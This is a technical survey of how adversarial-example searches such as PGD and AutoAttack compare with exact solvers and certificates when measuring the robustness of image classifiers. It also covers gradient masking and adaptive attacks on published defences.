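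The same paper suggests why the two datasets differ. Near the test images, the robust CIFAR-10 networks behaved almost linearly, so the main difficulty was choosing which wrong label to aim for. The MNIST network was much less linear, and the search needed more starts to get past poor local maxima.

Searches that don't use gradients test the stronger inference, that the maxima found are close to global. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) includes one such search, Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. These are the average error rates for adversarially trained networks, with a budget of 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

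| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, as used in training | 8.6% | 55.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.9% | 55.0% |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps | 15.2% | 57.3% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 steps | 19.6% | 50.6% |

On MNIST, a random search called Square Attack found nearly twice as many errors as 100-step PGD, so PGD was not close to the worst case there. This doesn't refute the conjecture about first-order attacks, because Square Attack doesn't use gradients. But Auto-PGD is a first-order attack, and it outperformed PGD with the same number of steps, so the conjecture can't hold for PGD under all settings. On CIFAR-10, both gradient searches beat Square Attack, but the true worst-case error could still be higher than either found. Measuring how far a search falls short of the worst case requires an exact solver.

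### The shape of the loss under adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues compare their clusters to the many minima with similar values that the loss is commonly believed to have as a function of the weights. But the loss as a function of the input is a different landscape, and adversarial training affects the two differently.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* studies the landscape over the weights. With larger budgets, training ended in sharper minima, where a small change to the weights raises the worst-case loss more steeply. The paper attributes this to adversarial examples, which can change abruptly when the weights change. To test this, the researchers moved the weights of trained CIFAR-10 networks slightly in two opposite directions and compared the input changes that PGD produced. The input changes were very similar when the weights moved along a random line, but much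 less alike when they moved along the line of greatest curvature. This would make sense if an input has many separate maxima with similar losses, because a small change to the weights could then determine which one PGD reaches.

Adversarial training tends to flatten the loss over the inputs, which brings the results of simple and multi-step attacks closer together. For a CIFAR-10 network in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, additional training on adversarial examples cut the difference in accuracy between FGSM and 20-step PGD from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. If the loss is close to linear throughout the perturbation set, a high maximum that every run misses is less likely, so agreement between runs is better evidence that they have found the worst case. But agreement alone can't show that the loss is close to linear, and tests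 of curvature at sampled points could miss a small region where the loss rises sharply.

### Diagnostics from the search path

A tester can also record what happens during each run. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes several automatic checks, including one that flags a run if the network classifies its final point correctly but misclassified an earlier one. The PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of a run even when the network had misclassified an earlier one. Restarts don't reliably reveal this fault, because all the runs use the same code and may all discard their best points.

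Loss curves are harder to interpret. Durgule recorded PGD paths for one small network design on the clothing-image dataset Fashion-MNIST, with 3,000 images per trained model. The two adversarially trained networks had very similar average loss curves, which ended at 0.39 and 0.44, but their accuracies under attacks with a budget of 0.2 were 8.4% and 68.2%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a network is. However, the curves came from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. The results support a narrower conclusion, that a loss curve at one budget can be a poor guide to robustness at a larger one.

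## How much does the search miss when the exact worst case is known?

For small networks, an exact solver can be used to measure how much the search misses. For each test image, the solver either returns an adversarial example or proves that none exists within the perturbation budget. The share of images with an adversarial example is the true worst-case error. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents such a solver and compares its results with PGD's on the same networks.

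### A network as a mixed-integer program

Many classifiers consist of linear layers and ReLU units, which are on when their input is positive and off otherwise. If the pattern of on and off units were fixed, the network would be a linear function of the pixels, and the worst input would be easy to find. The problem is hard because the pattern changes with the input.

Tjeng and colleagues give each undecided unit a binary variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y must satisfy

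y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first requires z to be at least 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

An ℓ∞ budget adds two linear constraints per pixel, and a final condition requires some wrong label to outscore the correct one. Linear constraints combined with whole-number variables make a mixed-integer linear program, for which commercial solvers exist. If the solver finds a solution, its pixel values are an adversarial example. If the solver proves that no solution exists, no perturbation within that budget can make the network misclassify the image.

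Consider a network with one input, which can change by any δ between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units. Suppose the label changes when the following function exceeds 0.4:

f(δ) = ReLU(δ) − 2 · ReLU(δ − 0.5)

The two units have four possible patterns:

| First unit | Second unit | Values of δ | f(δ) | Highest f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 0.5 | δ | 0.5 |
| On | On | 0.5 to 1 | 1 − δ | 0.5 |
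| Off | On | None | – | – |

The true maximum is 0.5, so an adversarial example exists. Gradient ascent from a random start misses it half the time, because f is flat wherever δ is negative.

With n undecided units there are 2ⁿ patterns, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with n. In practice, many units are decided before the main search. The solver first computes l and u for each unit, and a unit whose input cannot change sign needs no binary variable. In the example, a budget of 0.4 would keep the second unit's input between −0.9 and −0.1, so that unit would always be off. The solver can also ignore any wrong label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score.

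One of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks had 4,804 ReLUs, of which only 121 on average were undecided at ε = 0.1. That still allows more than 10³⁶ on/off patterns, but the solver uses quick bounds to rule out large groups of them at once. It averaged about two branches and 3.5 seconds per image. The full test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

### PGD error and exact error

Tjeng and colleagues found the exact worst-case error of four MNIST networks with this architecture. Each network had its own training budget and was trained to lower a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss rather than the loss found by PGD.

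| Budget | Clean error | PGD error | Exact error | Shortfall (points) | Share of true rise found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 | 57% |

The last column shows the PGD error minus the clean error, divided by the exact error minus the clean error. Without the subtraction, images that the network already gets wrong would count as successes and make PGD look better than it is. At ε = 0.4, the PGD error is 80% of the exact error, but PGD found only 57% of the additional errors that allowed changes can cause.

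The table doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, because each row describes a different network and the clean error rises steeply too. A more thorough search might also have found some of the missed errors. Tjeng and colleagues call PGD a strong attack but don't report the number of steps, step size or number of restarts behind these figures, and their separate analysis of missed images used a single random start.

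The results at small budgets are similar for other kinds of network. An adversarially trained MNIST network with 400 ReLUs had a clean error of 4.02%, a PGD error of 9.03% and an exact error of 9.74% at ε = 0.1, so PGD found 88% of the rise in error. For a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 2/255, the solver ran out of time on a few images, but its results imply that PGD found between 82% and 85% of the rise.

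### Misses close to the budget

The solver can also compute the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by this distance and measured PGD's success rate in each group. The rate was very high when the nearest adversarial example was close to the image, but it dropped sharply as the distance approached the budget.

They attribute this to the share of starting points that lead to an adversarial example. If the nearest adversarial example is 0.05 away and the budget is 0.4, adversarial examples probably make up a large part of the perturbation set, and many starting points lead to one. If the nearest is 0.39 away, probably far fewer do.

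For these images, a small difference in loss may also decide whether the label changes. The search can then greatly underestimate the worst-case error even when it only slightly underestimates the worst-case loss.

Among images whose nearest adversarial examples were equally far away and well within the budgets, PGD succeeded less often on networks trained for larger budgets, so distance alone does not explain its misses.

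Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this pattern. Training that places as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget would produce a network that looks robust under PGD but is not. Ordinary robust training might do this to a lesser degree by accident, since it pushes adversarial examples outwards and may leave some just inside the budget.

### A more thorough search

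Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that PGD missed errors even with 200 steps and 10 restarts. In one example, a small convolutional network seemed robust at ε = 0.1 and still classified the worst version of a handwritten 8 that PGD found as an "eight". An exhaustive search found another allowed change that made the network classify the image as a "two".

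They also computed a verified error for whole test sets, using Tjeng and colleagues' formulation with a limit of 10 minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a cheaper proof, and if that failed too, they counted the image as an error. The verified error can therefore be too high but never too low, and the exact error lies between it and the PGD error. These are the results for networks trained with interval bound propagation, a method explained below:

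| Dataset and budget | Clean error | PGD error | Verified error | Minimum share of true rise found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 90% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% | 79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 70% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 84% |

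The last three MNIST rows have the same clean error and the same training budget of 0.4, so they probably describe a single network. If so, they are better evidence than Tjeng and colleagues' table that a larger budget at test time makes the search harder. The gap between PGD error and verified error grows from 0.58 to 4.54 percentage points. Unresolved images could account for some of this growth, but on another MNIST network the solver failed to finish on only 58 of 10,000 images at ε = 0.3.

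The thorough search did much better on a network trained by essentially the same method as Tjeng and colleagues' four. At ε = 0.3, that network had a clean error of 13.52%, a PGD error of 26.16% and a verified error of 26.92%, so PGD found at least 94% of the rise in error. Tjeng and colleagues' PGD found 79% at the same ε. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that a weaker search caused part of the earlier shortfall.

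Gowal and colleagues could not verify their adversarially trained networks within the time limit. At ε = 0.3, the best of these had a PGD error of 3.73%, lower than the 6.12% for the network in the table. But its exact error could be anywhere from 3.73% to 100%, while the other network's is at most 8.05%, so we can't tell from these results which network is more robust.

This also limits what the exact comparisons show about PGD in general. Solvers do best on networks with few undecided units. Such networks are closer to linear around each image, which should help gradient search too, so PGD may miss more on the networks that solvers can't handle.

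### Bounds from above

When an exact solution would take too long, a certificate can still limit the worst-case error from above. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is one of the simplest ways to compute one. It tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, then its outputs have

midpoints Wμ + b  and  half-widths |W|r

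where W holds the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values and b the layer's constants. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval. If, at the last layer, the correct label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, no allowed change can cause an error. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

IBP also gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss. The tester takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest for every other label, and computes the cross-entropy loss from them. Gowal and colleagues trained their networks to lower a mixture of this limit and the clean loss.

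IBP's weakness is that it treats the units as independent. In the two-unit example, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so IBP gives an upper bound on f of 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. The true maximum is 0.5. Reaching 1 would require δ = 1 for the first unit and δ ≤ 0.5 for the second, but both units receive the same δ.

A convex relaxation gives a tighter limit. It uses the same constraints as the exact program but allows each a to take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which is much faster to solve. On a graph of y against z, the bent line of the ReLU becomes a filled triangle. In the example, the relaxation allows the first unit's output to be as high as (δ + 1)/2, and the highest value of f is 0.75, at δ = 0.5. If the label changed only when f exceeded 0.6, the image would be safe, but neither IBP nor the relaxation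 could prove it.

More computing time doesn't remove this gap. Tjeng and colleagues note that the triangle is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU when the only information about a unit's input is that it lies between l and u. A tighter limit needs constraints that connect different units, or a split into cases. For example, the solver can consider the second unit's two states separately. When that unit is off, δ is at most 0.5, which narrows the first unit's range and lowers the relaxation's limit to 0.5. When it is on, the first unit must be on too, and the limit is again 0.5. This single split closes the gap, and an exact solver keeps splitting in this way until it has an answer.

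Tjeng and colleagues tested several certificates on two small MNIST networks with ordinary training. On average, the best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the gap was wider for the deeper network. At half the true distance, a network that is safe up to 0.1 would be certified only up to 0.05.

The best earlier certificates for the four networks in the first error table were also further from the truth than PGD was:

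| Budget | PGD error | Exact error | Certified limit | PGD too low by | Certificate too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 3.09 | 9.24 |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 9.76 | 13.51 |

The certificates did worse even though training had made the networks easier to certify by the same method. But without knowing the exact error, a tester would not know which end of the range was closer to it.

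Training can make a loose method much tighter. For Gowal and colleagues' MNIST network at ε = 0.3, IBP alone gave a limit of 8.21%, compared with 8.05% from the much slower solver. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP gave 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98%.

Networks that are easy to certify can be much less accurate. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the IBP-trained network misclassified 50.51% of unmodified images, compared with 20.33% for an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, an IBP-trained network was certified to have an error of at most 93.87% at ε = 1/255. It misclassified 84.04% of unmodified images, more than the 70.03% that an adversarially trained network misclassified under PGD.

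### A wide bracket

The error of the network from *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* was certified to be at most 35%. PGD found an error of 11.51% at ε = 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues' solver found adversarial examples for 14.36% of the images but reached its limit of 20 minutes per image on another 16.45%, so the exact error is known only to be between 14.36% and 30.81%.

The solver could not resolve some of the 10,000 images, but the original certificate covers 372 of these, which lowers the upper bound on the worst-case error to 27.09%. The clean error is 4.18%, so PGD found between 32% and 72% of the true rise in error.

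This network has only 500 ReLUs, about a tenth as many as the networks that the solver handled in seconds. But on average 298 of its ReLUs were undecided, and the solver could not eliminate any wrong labels in advance. The problem became easier when Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. The clean error barely changed, at 4.22%, and the bracket narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%. This result applies only to the modified network, but it is weak evidence that the original's exact error is nearer the lower end of its bracket.

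The bounds also depend on the solver. For the network with an exact error of 4.38%, replacing the commercial solver Gurobi with the open-source GLPK gave bounds of 3.50% and 7.30%. The lower bound is below PGD's 4.11%, so a slow exact solver with a time limit can find fewer errors than a gradient search.

### The reach of current verifiers

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares the leading verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven tools on 25 sets of problems. Each tool had at most six hours per set, enough for, say, 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The next competition was due in July 2026, so the tools may have improved since.

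α,β-CROWN combines fast relaxations with splitting into cases. It also uses gradient ascent, but to adjust the relaxation instead of the input. Every setting it tries gives a valid bound, so stopping early only makes the certificate looser.

The 2025 problems covered a wide range of network sizes:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
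| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Residual networks, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image generators joined to a second network | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 1–150,528 |

The tools faced all of these problems but did not necessarily solve them all. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The largest generator network has 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change.

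Some "safe" verdicts are weaker than others. NNV, which came fifth, includes a method for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. SobolBox, which came seventh, relies on sampling, and its developer describes its "safe" results as high-confidence but unsound. A wrong answer lost a tool 150 points, while a correct one earned 10. But the organisers usually did not know the right answer in advance, so they could detect a wrong "safe" verdict only if another tool produced a working counterexample.

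The vision transformer problems remain difficult. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, used two networks with only two or three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60%. For each network, they kept 100 images for which PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found no adversarial example at ε = 1/255 and a simple certificate could not prove safety. They allowed 100 seconds per image. Huang and colleagues' 200-step PGD found far more errors than their 10-step version on ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as these networks.

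## Why can a vulnerable model pass a gradient search?

Some networks have adversarial examples near almost every image, but their gradients give a search no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking. The highest loss the search finds can then stay close to the clean loss while the worst-case loss is many times higher.

### Gradients that round to zero

The earlier example used a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5), a margin of 0.3 and a budget of 0.1. Multiplying its weights and its constant by 1,000 doesn't change the sign of any score, so every prediction stays the same, but the search stops working.

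| | Original | Multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.3 | 300 |
| Clean loss | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Factor in the gradient, −1/(1 + e^margin) | −0.43 | −5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |
| Loss after FGSM | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| True highest loss | 0.72 | 50 |

The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the second factor to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves away from the original input. But moving each of the three inputs by 0.1 in the right direction would lower the margin by 350, to −50, and give a loss of 50. Fewer than one in ten random starts land where the margin is low enough that the gradient doesn't round to zero. With hundreds of pixels, the share would usually be much smaller, because random changes mostly cancel out.

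*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network in which almost all entries of the gradient were zero. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. Dividing the network's scores by a positive constant cannot change its predictions, but it made PGD far more effective, and a combination of searches lowered accuracy to 40.22%. The network's designers had reported 43.17%, so their own tests had mostly avoided the problem.

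Rounding can also distort a gradient without erasing it. If z stands for the scores and p for the probabilities, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum of p_i∇z_i over the wrong labels i

With two labels, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_y to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. The first term then becomes zero while the second does not, so the search follows only the gradient that raises the wrong label's score and ignores the one that lowers the correct label's. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this kind of rounding, along with underflow to zero, as a major reason PGD overestimates robustness.

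### Choosing what to maximise

Cross-entropy has another weakness when there are three or more labels, which is that the change with the highest loss may not cause an error. Suppose only two changes to an image are allowed:

| Change | Correct label | Label B | Label C | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.80 | Wrong |

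A perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would return the first change. This correctly identifies the worst-case loss, but a tester measuring the worst-case error would wrongly count the image as safe.

Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids this problem. It is the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, so it is positive exactly when the network makes an error. It has no exponentials to saturate. In the classifier with the multiplied weights, it rises steadily from −300 to 50 as the input moves towards the worst change.

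Very large or small scores could in principle still cause rounding errors, so Croce and Hein divide this loss by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. If the correct label scores 300 and the others 0 and −100, the DLR loss is −300/400 = −0.75. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.75. The formula needs at least three labels.

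Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks. With the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best, average accuracy under attack was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD lowered these figures to 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%. Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses therefore lowered average accuracy more than changing the step-size rule did. On individual networks, the Carlini–Wagner loss left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

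Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but first rescale the scores so that the top two differ by a chosen amount t. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, and the 2025 paper derives the value of t that minimises the effect of rounding. With two labels, the size of the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + e^t), which is 0.269 at t = 1 and peaks at 0.278 when t is about 1.28. The new value therefore can't make much difference with two labels, though it may with more. Yu and colleagues report that the 2025 version outperformed cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss, DLR and their earlier version on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

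A tester can record the cross-entropy at every point the search visits, even if a different loss guides the search. The highest recorded value is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

### Nine defences from 2018

Some defences mask gradients by design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network, but none offered a proof. The new searches used each paper's own budget and ran for between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients, and the searches defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

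Thermometer encoding is the simplest example. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A brightness of 0.69 gives the same code, and just above 0.7 another digit switches to one. The code doesn't change between these jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally to get its output but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They named this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The gradient it gives is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to adversarial examples.

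Some defences include a random step, such as resizing each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size may not help with the next, so the search averages the gradient over many random draws at every step. This method is called expectation over transformation.

| Defence | Obstacle to the search | Published accuracy | Accuracy after re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Staircase function | 80% | 30% |
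| Image transformations, ImageNet | Non-differentiable and random processing | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Very long computation | 46% | 9% |

PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards typical training images before the network classifies it. Backpropagation through the generative model's many steps makes the gradient vanish. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against this defence too.

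The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its designers' claims.

Masking can occur without step functions or randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in networks that are differentiable throughout.

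### Searching without gradients

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the same year using SPSA, a search that needs only the network's outputs. SPSA moves every pixel up or down by a small fixed amount, choosing the directions at random. It measures the loss after these moves and after the reverse moves from the same starting point, and the difference shows whether that combination raises or lowers the loss. Averaging over many random combinations gives an estimated gradient. Because the moves have a finite size, they can cross the flat parts of a staircase-shaped loss.

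One defence compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Compression rounds values off, so ordinary gradients were unavailable. The earlier test instead used adversarial examples made for the undefended network, and the defended network kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet. Attacking the whole system with SPSA reduced accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a weak test that also used examples made for the undefended network, and SPSA reduced this to 10%.

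A vulnerable defence can also pass its original tests without masking gradients. The ImageNet defence whose accuracy fell from 75% to 0% cleaned images with a neural network that had usable gradients. Its designers had also tested it with examples made for the undefended network, and ordinary PGD on the complete system defeated it.

Uesato and colleagues also used SPSA to check whether adversarial training hides weaknesses from PGD. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of images. This is fairly good evidence that the network's accuracy was not due to masking. But SPSA is much less efficient than gradient search, so its failure on an image is weaker evidence about the network's safety there than a success would be.

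### Tests adapted to each defence

By 2020, most designers were testing their defences with searches tailored to those defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences from three leading conferences. For each, they read the paper and code, guessed why the original test might have failed, and built a simpler search aimed at that weakness. All thirteen defences proved much weaker than their papers had claimed.

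One of them trained several networks to disagree with each other and combined their predictions. The paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Its PGD test took ten steps of ε/10, too few to cross from one edge of the budget to the other. Tramèr and colleagues mostly just improved the settings:

| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
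| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts | 7% |
| Followed by a search along the decision boundary | 5% |
| Boundary search repeated a few times | 0% |

The boundary search starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, far from the original, and moves closer while keeping the wrong label. It succeeded on images where more PGD steps no longer helped.

Another defence took a logarithm straight after a function that squeezes scores into the range 0 to 1, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these operations and using the Carlini–Wagner loss cut accuracy from 57% to under 20%. Targeting each wrong label in turn, with five starting points for each, cut accuracy to below 5%.

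Rescaling the scores does not always fix the search. A third network classified an image by finding the nearest of several fixed points, one per label. It gave its top label a score near 0 and the other labels scores near −200, much like the classifier with the multiplied weights. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy under the gradient search only from 24% to 18%, but a search that moved the image's internal representation directly towards a wrong label's point lowered it to under 0.5%.

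If a defence also rejects suspicious inputs, a search must find an input that both fools the classifier and avoids rejection. One detector flagged images whose scores changed unusually when it added noise. It easily caught the extremely confident errors that PGD produces, so pushing the loss higher did not help. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for changes that gave the image the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. When they also averaged over the noise, every attack fooled the classifier, and the detector's success rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to 0%.

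These cases needed different remedies, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

### Training against a weak search

Weak searches do more harm when they are used in training. Adversarial training lowers the loss that the search finds, either by lowering the worst-case loss, as intended, or by making the search fall further short of it. The training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. In catastrophic overfitting under FGSM training, for example, the search falls further short.

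Thermometer encoding did the same on a smaller scale. Its designers trained a network with the encoding against a seven-step search adapted to it. The network reached 80% accuracy under that search but 30% under BPDA. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

A more extreme case is k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny input changes alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is of little use for predicting the loss at nearby points. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near the image at each step of their attack. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

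Selection can have a similar effect even without adversarial training. If researchers try many designs and publish the one that scores best under a weak search, they favour designs with a large shortfall. Testing the final model with a search not used in training or selection gives some protection.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would not depend on the tester's skill. Their AutoAttack runs four searches with fixed settings:

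- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a version of DLR that aims at one wrong label at a time, with 100 steps for each of nine labels.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error, again with nine target labels.
- Square Attack, the random search described earlier, with up to 5,000 trials.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, the result differed from the published figure by 0.03 points, and its designers had used a search with 180 restarts that needed much more computation than AutoAttack.

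Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show why the mixture matters. They come from Mądry and colleagues, Zhang and Xu, Pang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues, who designed k-winners-take-all. The figures are accuracies, so a lower figure means the search found more errors.

| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
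| Zhang and Xu | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The full set of attacks beats the cross-entropy search by less than one percentage point on Mądry and colleagues' network and by 89 points on Pang and colleagues' network. On the latter, FAB found no errors beyond those the network already made on clean images, while random search found more errors than either version of Auto-PGD.

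The extra searches add little on networks with reliable gradients. Doldo and colleagues note that ordinary PGD on ImageNet networks usually gives an accuracy within 1% of that from the full set of searches. But a tester doesn't know in advance whether a network's gradients are reliable.

AutoAttack can still greatly overestimate a network's robustness. It left 18.50% accuracy on one network with the k-winners-take-all defence, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' tailored search left 0.16% on another. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, which is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' view that a strong test needs human judgement.

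### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest masked gradients. They differ in what they prove.

| Sign | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One step finds more errors than many steps | The many-step search missed errors | Whether the network or the settings are at fault |
| Random search, or examples made for another network, find errors that gradient search missed | The gradient search missed errors | How many more exist |
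| A much larger budget does not raise the error | Nothing certain, unless the error falls | Whether the error has really levelled off |
| Some images survive an unlimited budget | The search fails at that budget | How badly it fails at the budget of interest |

The first sign appeared in Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing experiment because the step size was too small, so a tester should rule out poor settings before blaming the network. The second appeared with thermometer encoding, where examples made for another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own search, with full access to the gradients, lowered it only to 80%.

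A network may be fairly robust even when a gradient-free attack lowers its accuracy more than gradient search does. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, accuracy was 88.56% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 90.57% under Auto-PGD, which does. The gradient-based estimate was therefore only about two points too high. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for measuring how much a network masks its gradients, since most tests show only whether it does.

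The last sign rests on the fact that if every pixel can take any value, any image can become any other. Accuracy must then be 0% unless the network gives every image the same label. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of voting and adversarial machine learning, found that one network kept 16% accuracy under a many-step search that could change every pixel to any value.

A budget of half the brightness range is enough for a similar check. An attack can then turn every pixel mid-grey, making all images identical, so with ten equally common labels no deterministic network can keep more than 10% accuracy. The defence with the unstable logarithm had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. Its designers cited the rapid fall in accuracy as evidence against masking, but accuracy should have fallen to 10% or less.

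The absence of warning signs is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the paper on the noise-based detector, but their search later evaded the detector every time.

### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as the standard tool. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the main CIFAR-10 list, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, held 98 robust models, all published between 2018 and 2024.

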